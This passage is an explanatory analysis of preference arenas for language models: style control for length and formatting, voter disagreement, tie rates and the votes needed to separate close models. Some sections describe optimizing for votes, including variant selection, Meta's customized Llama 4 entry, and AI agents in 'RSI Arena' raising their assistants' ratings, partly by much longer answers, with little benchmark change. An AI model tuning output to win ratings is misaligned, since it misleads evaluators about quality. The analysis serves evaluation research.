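Maximum likelihood then estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B in the votes where its answer is longer, the length coefficient goes up, but if A does equally well whatever the lengths, its wins count towards its strength. The resulting ratings predict votes between answers that match in length and formatting.

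LMSYS estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer gains 0.249 logits, or 43 rating points, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even matchup from 50% to 56.2%. Suppose A leads B by 60 points without style control, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer on average. Style control would attribute about 43 of those points to length, leaving A with a lead of about 17.

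All language models share the same length coefficient, so a model that pads its answers loses as many points for the same extra length as a model that explains more steps.

### The coefficients on two arenas

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted the four features to Arena votes again in April 2025, along with emoji and tone. Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of the same four features from the *RSI Arena* votes, first for the original ten assistants and then after the AI agents had trained them further.

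| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum, in rating points | 56 | 52 | 118 | 126 |

The last row shows the advantage of an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all four features. On Arena, length accounts for more than three-quarters of that advantage. In *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text have the largest coefficients in the first round and length has the largest in the second, but the sum hardly changes between rounds.

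Individual coefficients are hard to estimate because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. LMSYS found that the list coefficient rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when it left out length. The *RSI Arena* estimates are also based on only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The first-round interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370, which includes Arena's value.

The sum may be larger in *RSI Arena* partly because one standard deviation is a bigger difference there. In the first round, the median answer was 61 tokens long for the assistant that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained and 519 for the one that GPT-6 Astra trained.

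The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in that round. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These raw shares overstate the effect of length itself, because the assistants that voters preferred even after controlling for style also tended to write longer answers.

Tone seems to matter less than length. In Chen and colleagues' data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure does not control for which models wrote the answers. In the fit that does, no tone coefficient exceeds 0.043 in absolute value, and the emoji coefficient is close to zero.

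### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* extends style control to 13 features: five kinds of formatting, length, and seven properties of the language, such as readability and sentence length. It uses 137,293 decisive French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text that the voter had seen by then. They measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words within a moving window of 50 words, so the result hardly depends on the length of the answer.

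The joint model includes all 13 features and the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. A lead of one standard deviation in bold text is associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning (18 rating points), compared with 16.8% for vocabulary variety (27 points) and 8.3% for length (14 points). An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to only 52.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with Arena's because the researchers standardised the raw difference between two answers, not the relative difference.

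The formatting estimates depend heavily on what else is in the model:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Testing a feature alone mixes its effect with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Differences between language models also distort the estimates. When the researchers did not control for the models' strengths, the joint estimate rose to 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary variety, presumably because popular models tend to use bold text and varied vocabulary.

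A single coefficient also averages over different situations. Length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers but 6.3% among longer ones. The estimate for code blocks was +13.1% on coding requests and −6.1% on writing requests, although the researchers sorted the requests with a rough keyword method. The estimate for bold text was 15.8% when users voted after one message and 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

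Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43, even though the ratings before and after the adjustment correlated at 0.931. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Shifted gaps and shrunken gaps

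If one language model usually writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than another, style shifts the rating gap between them and can reverse their order. When two models have the same habits but the length and formatting of their answers vary from prompt to prompt, style shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse the order.

Length and formatting can shift ratings substantially. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own assistant, which served as a reference, led DeepSeek's by 386 points without style control and by 207 with it, so the fit attributes 179 points of the lead to length and formatting. Style control also narrowed the spread among the ten agents' assistants from 365 points to 208.

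Much smaller shifts can change the order of closely rated models. If Arena did not correct for length, a length advantage of 0.6 standard deviations would add 26 points at the 2024 coefficient, which is the gap between Arena's first and tenth models. When LMSYS first applied style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

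Variation in style from answer to answer shrinks the rating gap much less. Suppose A is 100 points stronger than B, and style adds 43 points to A's lead on half the prompts and subtracts 43 on the other half. A's share is 69.5% on the first half and 58.1% on the second. The average of 63.8% corresponds to a gap of 98.5 points, so the style differences reduce A's lead by only 1.5 points.

The averaging formula for voters who disagree gives a rough upper limit for real votes. Here, s is the standard deviation of style's total contribution to the log-odds. The largest possible s is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which occurs when all the features vary together so that their effects add up.

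| Votes | Largest possible s | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | 0.32 | at least 98% |
| *RSI Arena*, second round | 0.74 | at least 92% |
| Compar:IA, all 13 features | 0.92 | at least 88% |

The true shrinkage should usually be smaller, because the features are not perfectly correlated and some of their variation comes from lasting differences between models. On Arena, variation in the four measured features therefore shrinks gaps by at most 2%. In the earlier example, where voters picked winners at random on half of the tasks with equal outcomes, gaps shrank by 60%.

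This estimate assumes that a given style difference adds the same amount to the log-odds of every vote. If voters instead use style mainly to choose between two correct answers, the average coefficient could be modest even when the shrinkage is as drastic as the earlier one from 417 points to 31. The estimate also leaves out unmeasured features, such as how clearly an answer explains its main point.

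Style control is therefore a poor remedy for compression. It can undo the small shrinkage that measured style causes, but it also removes any lead that comes from longer answers. In *RSI Arena*, the higher-rated assistants mostly wrote longer answers, so style control narrowed the rating gaps overall.

### When length is part of the quality

Long answers may win because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and can make it more accurate. Longer answers would then win more often even if voters cared only about accuracy, and the length coefficient would be positive. Style control would therefore lower the score of a model whose lead came from careful reasoning.

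The votes alone can't show how often formatting sways voters. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher ratings when style was not controlled for (a correlation of 0.60). Formatting may win votes, or better models may organise their answers better.

Benchmarks offer an outside check. If length and formatting mostly distort the votes, removing their influence should bring the ranking closer to measures that don't involve preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* compares three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven such measures, using rank correlations:

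| Benchmark | What it covers | Models | No control | Formatting only | All 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | broad capability | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | mixed tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
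| SciCode | scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | programming | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and controlling for everything lowered it on six, so the table doesn't support the idea that adjusted ratings measure capability better. It also doesn't prove that style control makes a ranking worse. The 95% interval for every change includes zero, and the seven results are not independent because the benchmarks cover many of the same models. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the public leaderboard.

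In *RSI Arena*, style control lowered the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.72. These are rank correlations, so they don't reflect the size of differences in progress or ratings.

When the researchers controlled for formatting, the Compar:IA ranking's correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking rose from 0.768 to 0.808, though this change too could be due to chance. Agreement between two arenas would in any case be weak evidence about task success, since their voters may share the same tastes.

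The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Separating bias from quality would take an experiment that randomly varies an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

### Choosing and training models for votes

Companies can also select models for the votes they attract. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's vision leaderboard. Some of the researchers disclose that they had submitted Cohere models to Arena.

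The highest of several scores can reflect luck as well as real differences. To estimate the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 10 will be about 23 points above the average, and the best of 27 about 30 points above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger simulated gains, but its figures are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

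In *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), LMArena had counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations and presented them as a way to give the community access to frontier models before launch. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, but asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release. New votes gradually correct a score inflated by luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really prefer.

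The Llama 4 variant that Meta entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the model it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, said it would add the public version, and updated its policies. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental variant dropped in rank when they controlled for formatting, length, emoji and tone, so part of its appeal came from presentation.

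Training on Arena data can have a larger effect than choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested each version on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts with a language-model judge. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to a gain of 204 rating points. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

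The second round of *RSI Arena* ran a similar test with human voters. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to train it. With style control, eight of the ten assistants improved relative to NVIDIA's, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark results changed little, and those changes had no clear relation to the rating changes (correlation of −0.19).

DeepSeek's assistant gained the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the gap by which it trailed NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Some of this gain probably reflects more useful answers, since a 61-token reply can easily leave out something the user needed. The rest could be an effect of length that the fit underestimates for very short answers. Data from Compar:IA suggests this, because length had a much stronger effect among short answers there.

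A company that selects variants by their style-controlled rating still has an incentive to favour any pleasing feature that Arena doesn't control for. Vocabulary variety could be one such feature. It is not among the four that Arena controls for, and in the French votes an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with a larger advantage than the same increase in length or bold text.

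## Does disagreement among voters shrink rating gaps?

The style coefficients in the rating formula are averages over all voters. If half the voters like lists and the other half dislike them just as much, the coefficient for lists will be close to zero, even though lists decide many votes. These differences in taste can also shrink the rating gap between two language models, because opposite preferences pull the pooled vote shares towards 50%.

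Vote shares also move towards 50% when voters are insensitive, meaning that they see no difference between two answers and pick one at random. Voters who disagree see a difference but value it differently. Separate ratings for each group of voters can deal with disagreement but not with insensitivity. Insensitive voters need more time, more expertise, or prompts that bring out the difference between the models.

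### What anonymous votes leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes without a tie button reveal how the preferences split, but not why. Suppose A's answer gets 60% of the votes against B's. Very different crowds could produce this result:

| Crowd | One person changes their vote when asked again | Two people vote differently | Ties, if allowed |
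|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of voters always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Every voter's preference fluctuates, favouring A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Every voter notices A's advantage 20% of the time and otherwise guesses | 48% | 48% | 80% |

Having the same person vote on the same comparison more than once reveals lasting disagreement, because people then contradict each other more often than they contradict their own earlier votes. A tie button reveals when voters are insensitive to the difference between two answers. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data, and the methods may work less well with real voters. Some may remember their first vote and repeat it, and arena voters often pick a winner when they could have called a tie.

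Arena normally collects one vote per prompt, so we can't tell from its votes how often people disagree about the same pair of answers. If A wins 60% of the votes overall, voters may split 60 to 40 on every prompt, or they may all agree that A is better on 60% of prompts and B on the rest. Showing the same two answers to several people would distinguish these cases, because two voters would differ 48% of the time in the first and never in the second. But with only one vote from each person, we couldn't tell whether people consistently disagree with each other or whether each person's preference fluctuates.

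If the platform knows which groups its voters belong to, it can compare the groups' vote shares. The comparison reveals lasting disagreement between groups, but not within them.

None of these methods shows whether a consistent preference is related to task success. Someone who can't check a proof but always prefers the longer one will vote the same way every time. Their votes would look like a firm opinion, even though they don't depend on whether the proof is correct.

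Nobody can learn the average strength of people's preferences from anonymous votes either, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains. In the earlier example with two camps, A's average lead was 1 logit, but the votes would have split the same way if every voter had preferred A by 0.45 logits.

### Do opposing votes on Arena show disagreement?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that Arena's single ranking hides strong disagreement, especially between users of different languages. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They left out "both are bad" votes and counted ties as half wins.

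The paper's first piece of evidence is that opposing votes on the same pair of models cancel out 72.28% of the decisive votes. (The abstract puts the share at "nearly two-thirds".) If a pair splits 64 to 36, then 72 of every 100 votes cancel, so the more popular model in a pair took about 64% of the votes on average.

Identical voters would produce the same split if the models were 100 rating points apart, and nearly all their votes would cancel if the models were equally strong. Moondra and colleagues also acknowledge that Arena pairs closely rated models more often, which increases the number of opposing votes. The 72% cancellation rate therefore shows that many matchups were close, but not that voters wanted different things.

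Moondra and colleagues also make the top of the leaderboard look closer than it is. They note that only 50 points separated first and 50th place on Arena in May 2026, and they convert this gap to a win probability of 53%. Their conversion uses base e, which would make a 400-point lead equal to odds of 2.7 to 1. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 50-point lead gives an expected vote share of 57%. They also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, but that depends on the margins of error. Arena's margins for the leading models were 3 to 10 points in November 2026, so a 50-point gap would be easy to detect.

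### Wide spreads in small groups

The main argument that disagreement shrinks rating gaps is that the gaps widen when Moondra and colleagues fit ratings separately for each language. They fitted 389 rankings, one to all the votes and the others to groups defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. According to the abstract, grouping by language increases the spread between the highest and lowest rating by two orders of magnitude. They conclude that people who use the same language agree much more than the whole crowd does.

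The size of this increase is a reason to doubt it, because it implies stronger agreement about two chatbots than any group of people has. If the global spread were only 100 points, a hundredfold increase would make it 10,000. That gap means odds of 10²⁵ to 1 on the Elo scale, and about 72 billion to 1 even with the paper's own conversion.

Small samples can produce such numbers. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 50 votes, but in a group with 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears in only about two on average. If the models were equally strong and there were no ties, about a dozen would win all their votes by luck. An unbeaten model has no finite maximum-likelihood strength, so its rating depends on details of the program that computes it.

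Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. If all 52 models were equally strong, the highest and lowest ratings would typically differ by about 350 points by chance in a group of 520 votes, but by only about 24 points in the full dataset.

Ratings can also be arbitrary when no votes link one group of models to another, as the paper illustrates with Italian creative-writing prompts. Voters there preferred the experimental Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Nova model. The fit ranked all four models, although the data contain no votes comparing a model from one pair with a model from the other.

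As a control, the paper fits rankings to random groups of votes, and these spread out much less than the language rankings. This would be strong evidence against sampling noise as the explanation for the wider language spread if the random groups had as few votes as the language groups, but the method section doesn't say that their sizes were matched. Task groups also have narrow spreads, and they are large. Every prompt belongs to at least one of the ten task categories, so these groups average more than 10,000 votes, while a language group can have as few as 50.

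Moondra and colleagues also report that the language rankings predict votes better than the global ranking does. But they tested each ranking on the votes they used to fit it. With 51 free strengths and 50 votes, a ranking can reproduce almost any set of votes. For example, a fair test would be to hold back some of the German votes and check whether the German ranking predicts them better than the global one does.

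### Five rankings that cover 96% of votes

The paper proposes replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings, called a portfolio. A ranking covers a vote if the probability it gave the winner meets a chosen threshold, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. One portfolio of five, chosen to cover at least 95% of votes at a 65% threshold, consists of the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge.

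Moondra and colleagues take this as evidence that most users fall into one of five clusters of preferences. But a portfolio covers a vote if any of its five rankings fits that vote, so the ranking is in effect chosen after the winner is known. A random ranking with very wide gaps covers half of all votes, so five independent ones cover 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%. Two such rankings would cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other.

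The global ranking does badly on this measure because its gaps are small. A model must be at least 108 points ahead to have a 65% predicted chance of winning, and few pairs on Arena are that far apart. A ranking based on the exact probability of every vote would also have low coverage if most matchups were close.

The researchers also use the portfolios to choose six language models, which cover about 39% of the votes at a stricter threshold, compared with 21% for the top six in the global ranking. These figures depend on the same small-group rankings, which the researchers also use to estimate how each voter would have judged models they never saw.

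Some of the differences between languages are probably still real. On average, the global top five models moved 5 to 14 places in the rankings for individual language families, and Grok 4 came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family. Some of this movement is probably noise, and some may reflect ability, because a model can write good English and poor Hausa. Voters in the two languages would then be judging answers of different quality, and a benchmark in each language could show the same difference. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate disagreement between people from noise in one person's votes, because its data don't identify voters.

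### Differences between age groups

HUMAINE, a study by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, gives better evidence about disagreement because it recorded who the voters were. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They sampled from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

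Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three messages, they judged the models on four qualities and named an overall winner or called a tie. The researchers fitted a Davidson model that gives each language model a general strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the results to match census data.

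Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The researchers measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank:

| Groups defined by | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why age matters most. The study had only three age groups per country, so they should have been at least as large on average as the ethnic and political groups.

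These differences affect the order of the models but probably do little to shrink the gaps. If the 28 models were spread evenly over 300 rating points, 2.8 places would equal about 31 points. If shifts for different models are independent, the earlier averaging formula implies that disagreement of that size between age groups would shrink gaps by only about 2%, or about 6% if the models were spread over 600 points. Disagreement within each age group could shrink the gaps further, but a comparison of age groups can't measure it.

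The study also doesn't show that older and younger people judge the same answers differently, because participants chose their own topics and the two groups may have asked about different things. To separate differences in taste from differences in topic, the researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

The fitted model adds up the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it may miss differences that depend on a combination of them. Petrova and colleagues checked for such differences in tie rates. Combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates between groups, depending on the country and the two characteristics combined. The largest effects appeared in the United Kingdom, where some of the combined groups were very small, such as the 26 Black supporters of Reform UK.

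### Tie rates by question

The tie rate in HUMAINE depended heavily on what the participants were judging:

| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Communication style and presentation | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

A low tie rate shows that people usually name a winner, but it doesn't show that their choices track real differences between models, even though Petrova and colleagues describe it as high discriminative power. A judge who decided by coin toss would never call a tie, but their votes would not separate the models. The 65% tie rate for trust may mean that the models behaved equally well, or that ordinary conversations gave people little to judge trust by.

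Task performance often did not decide the overall vote. People declared an overall tie in 9.7% of comparisons in the youngest group and 12.5% in the oldest. Subtracting these rates from the tie rates for task performance shows that in at least 22% of comparisons in the youngest group, and about 26% in the oldest, people saw no difference in task performance but still named an overall winner. One reason may be that most tasks were easy. GPT-4.1, which the researchers used to analyse the conversations, judged that 92.6% of them achieved the user's goal.

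Tie rates also affect HUMAINE's published scores, which count a tie as half a win. If one model takes 64% of the decisive votes on every question, its score corresponds to a lead of about 89 rating points on a question with 10% ties, but only 34 on one with 65% ties. The difference in tie rates between age groups has a much smaller effect. If the groups' decisive votes were equally one-sided, small rating gaps would be about 3% smaller in the oldest group than in the youngest.

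### Factions that pairwise votes cannot reveal

Even with unlimited votes on every pair of models, it can be impossible to tell how voters' rankings differ. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that split their votes in the same proportions on every pair of six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second consists of ten equal groups with varied rankings, and everyone's favourite is A, B or C.

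In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every matchup by 60 to 40, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ratings for both. But if people try only the three top-rated models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, while 40% of the first population will find the three models they like least.

Opposing factions also make the rating gaps hard to interpret. Every pair splits 60 to 40, which alone implies a gap of 70 points. But an equal-weight least-squares fit across all pairs puts neighbouring models only 23 points apart and A 117 points above F. In the first population, no voter finds any matchup close, because each voter always picks the same model from a given pair.

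Haghtalab and colleagues propose a fairness condition called local stability. The top k models on a leaderboard meet this condition if, for each excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one-third. Moving F into the top three would fix this.

They tested the condition in a simulation based on the same public Arena votes as Moondra's group. For 20 models, they fitted one ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories and generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users stayed very close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both violated local stability. With more variation, only the top five did, and with the most variation, neither did. The violations therefore depend on how tightly users are assumed to cluster,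 and the simulation can't show that such factions exist among Arena's voters.

The researchers' alternative rankings satisfied the condition in every simulation, but they require several votes from each user, on pairs chosen in response to earlier votes. A model could also move up because a minority strongly prefers it, and since the rankings give only an order, its new position could not be read directly as a win rate or as log-odds of task success.

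### Could one task-success scale match the pooled rating?

If voters disagreed to the same degree about every pair of models, disagreement would shrink every small or moderate rating gap by nearly the same factor. One correction could then make a single task-success scale match the ratings. One correction is not enough when voters disagree more about some pairs than others.

Suppose A and B are versions of one model and C is unrelated. Half the voters care about coding and the other half about creative writing, and their votes follow the models' success on the tasks they care about:

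| Pair | Gap in coding | Gap in writing | Average gap | Gap in pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 logit | 1 logit | 1 logit | 174 points |
| A over C | 3 logits | −1 logit | 1 logit | 78 points |
| B over C | 2 logits | −2 logits | 0 | 0 |

A has the same average lead over B and C, but its lead in the votes is more than twice as large over B, so no single correction factor can fix both leads. The leads in the votes also aren't additive, since A leads B by 174 points and B ties with C, but A leads C by only 78.

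Real votes show a similar pattern. As described earlier, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as one-sided, in log-odds, as their ratings against other models implied. If voters agreed completely about versions of the same model, and disagreement explained the whole multiplier, the gap that voters see between two unrelated models would vary across voters with a standard deviation of about 1.6 logits. That would shrink the measured gap to 73% of the average gap voters see. This estimate is rough because the multiplier may have other causes and differences between prompts have the same effect as differences between voters.

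Voters would have to disagree much more to halve the rating gaps, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 logits, or 500 rating points. If two models were equally popular overall, half the voters would then pick their favourite of the two at least 88% of the time. An arena could check for such consistent preferences by tracking voters across prompts.

Calculating separate ratings for each group recovers the gaps that group sees, provided its members agree. In the example above, the coders' ratings would put A 521 points above C, and the writers' ratings would put C 174 points above A. Each group's ratings could then be compared with success on that group's tasks. An overall success rate would depend on how much weight coding and writing get, and the votes don't determine those weights.

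Voters within most real groups also disagree, so fitting ratings separately for each group would undo only part of the shrinkage. Suppose voters differ with a standard deviation of 1.6 logits overall, and age-group averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Because variances add, the standard deviation within each age group is still 1.5 logits. Fitting ratings separately by age would raise the gaps from 73% to only 75% of their average size across voters. If the groups accounted for half the variance, separate ratings would raise the gaps to 83%.

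Splitting the votes into ten equal groups also makes each group's margins of error about three times as wide as those of the pooled rating. If voters in every group overlook the same mistakes, the gaps between models will shrink as much in the group ratings as they did in the pooled rating.

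## Can voters tell strong models apart?

Voters who can't check an answer can't reward a language model for getting it right. Some commentators conclude that preference ratings stop working once models become more capable than the people who judge them. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that people could easily see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, but that models at or above GPT-4's level are much harder to compare. When he asked about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, he got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better.

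In statistical terms, the claim is that discrimination falls as answers improve. Discrimination is how steeply a judge's votes respond to a real difference in quality. If it fell to zero, two strong models would get nearly the same rating no matter how far apart they were. But a small rating gap could also mean that the models are equally good, that the prompts are too easy to separate them, or that there are too few votes. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when an arena changes something:

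| Explanation | More votes | Harder prompts | Experts judge the same answers | Planted pairs with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can't tell | Gap stays small | Gap stays small | Gap widens | Voters often pick the wrong answer |
| Models are equal | Gap stays small | Gap stays small | Gap stays small | Voters pick the correct answer |
| Prompts are too easy | Gap stays small | Gap widens | Gap stays small | Voters pick the correct answer |
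| Too few votes | True gap emerges | Still unclear | Still unclear | Voters pick the correct answer |

The most direct test of whether voters notice mistakes would be for an arena to show them one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length and style, and count how often they chose the correct one. About 400 votes would measure an accuracy of 80% to within 4 percentage points. Repeating the test with mistakes from weaker and stronger models would show whether voters miss more mistakes as models improve.

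### The gaps at the top of Arena

On 22 November 2026, the top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard had ratings between 1,527 and 1,493. The leader should therefore get 54.9% of the votes against the model in 15th place. The copy of the leaderboard with margins of error, from the same month, also gives the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold:

| Rank | Company | Rating | Votes | Plausible ranks | Leader's expected share |
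|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 53.3% |
| 8 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Meta | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 | 54.2% |

Having too few votes explains why the order of the top two models is uncertain, but not why all the gaps are small. If the errors in the ratings are independent, the leader is 29 points ahead of the tenth-place model, give or take 11. Even at the upper end of that range, the leader would get only 55.7% of the votes against the tenth-place model. More votes would narrow the range, but they are very unlikely to reveal a gap of 100 points.

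The votes can also be evidence that voters rate two models nearly equally. The models in sixth and eighth place are 2 points apart, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the gap is probably no more than 7 points. This limit on the gap is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, which could mean that there were too few votes.

Ties account for little of the closeness between the leading models' ratings. When Arena fits the ratings to decisive votes alone, the top model's lead over Google's cheaper model near the bottom of the top ten grows from 29 points to 36. The vote counts in the two fits imply that voters picked a winner in about 76% of battles involving the leading models, although they could have called a tie. They may have noticed real advantages that favoured each model about equally often, voted on style, or guessed.

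### How many votes a small gap needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive votes needed to detect that a pair doesn't split evenly. For a test at the 5% significance level that finds a real difference 80% of the time, it is

votes needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²),

where the margin is the distance between the true vote share and 50%. A share of 52% has a margin of 0.02.

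| True vote share | Rating gap | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | about 200 |
| 55% | 35 points | about 780 |
| 52% | 14 points | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 points | about 19,600 |

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart. The top two models on 22 November were 7 points apart, so separating them by direct comparison would take about 19,600 decisive votes, or roughly 25,800 votes if 24% are ties. Arena's text leaderboard gained 50,263 votes across all models between 18 and 22 November, so at that rate this one pair would need all the platform's text votes for about two days.

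Two models can also be compared through votes against other models, but this takes more votes. If they meet only opponents of known strength, they need about four times as many decisive votes in total as a direct comparison would, or twice as many each. Arena acknowledged in 2025 that its reweighting of the votes also widens the margins of error and produces more tied ranks.

More votes can compensate for inattentive voters when the only question is which model is better, unless the voters guess every time. Suppose a perfect judge would give A 55% of the decisive votes. With a voter error rate of 20%, A's share falls to 53%, and the number of votes needed to identify the better model rises from 780 to about 2,200. With an error rate of 45%, the share falls to 50.5% and the number rises to about 78,500. The order would eventually become clear in both cases, but A's share would stay below 55%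 however many votes were collected.

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of them, the vote share was within 10 percentage points of 50%. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, and a test needs about 500 votes to detect a margin of that size 90% of the time. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often have too few votes and aren't evidence that two models are equal.

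That conclusion is sound, but the paper's abstract goes further, describing small margins as typical of most comparisons. In Lee's own Arena sample, half the pairs had margins of at least 32 points, large enough to detect with 26 votes. Small margins are much more typical of the current top of the leaderboard, where every pair among the top 15 is rated within 5 points of an even split.

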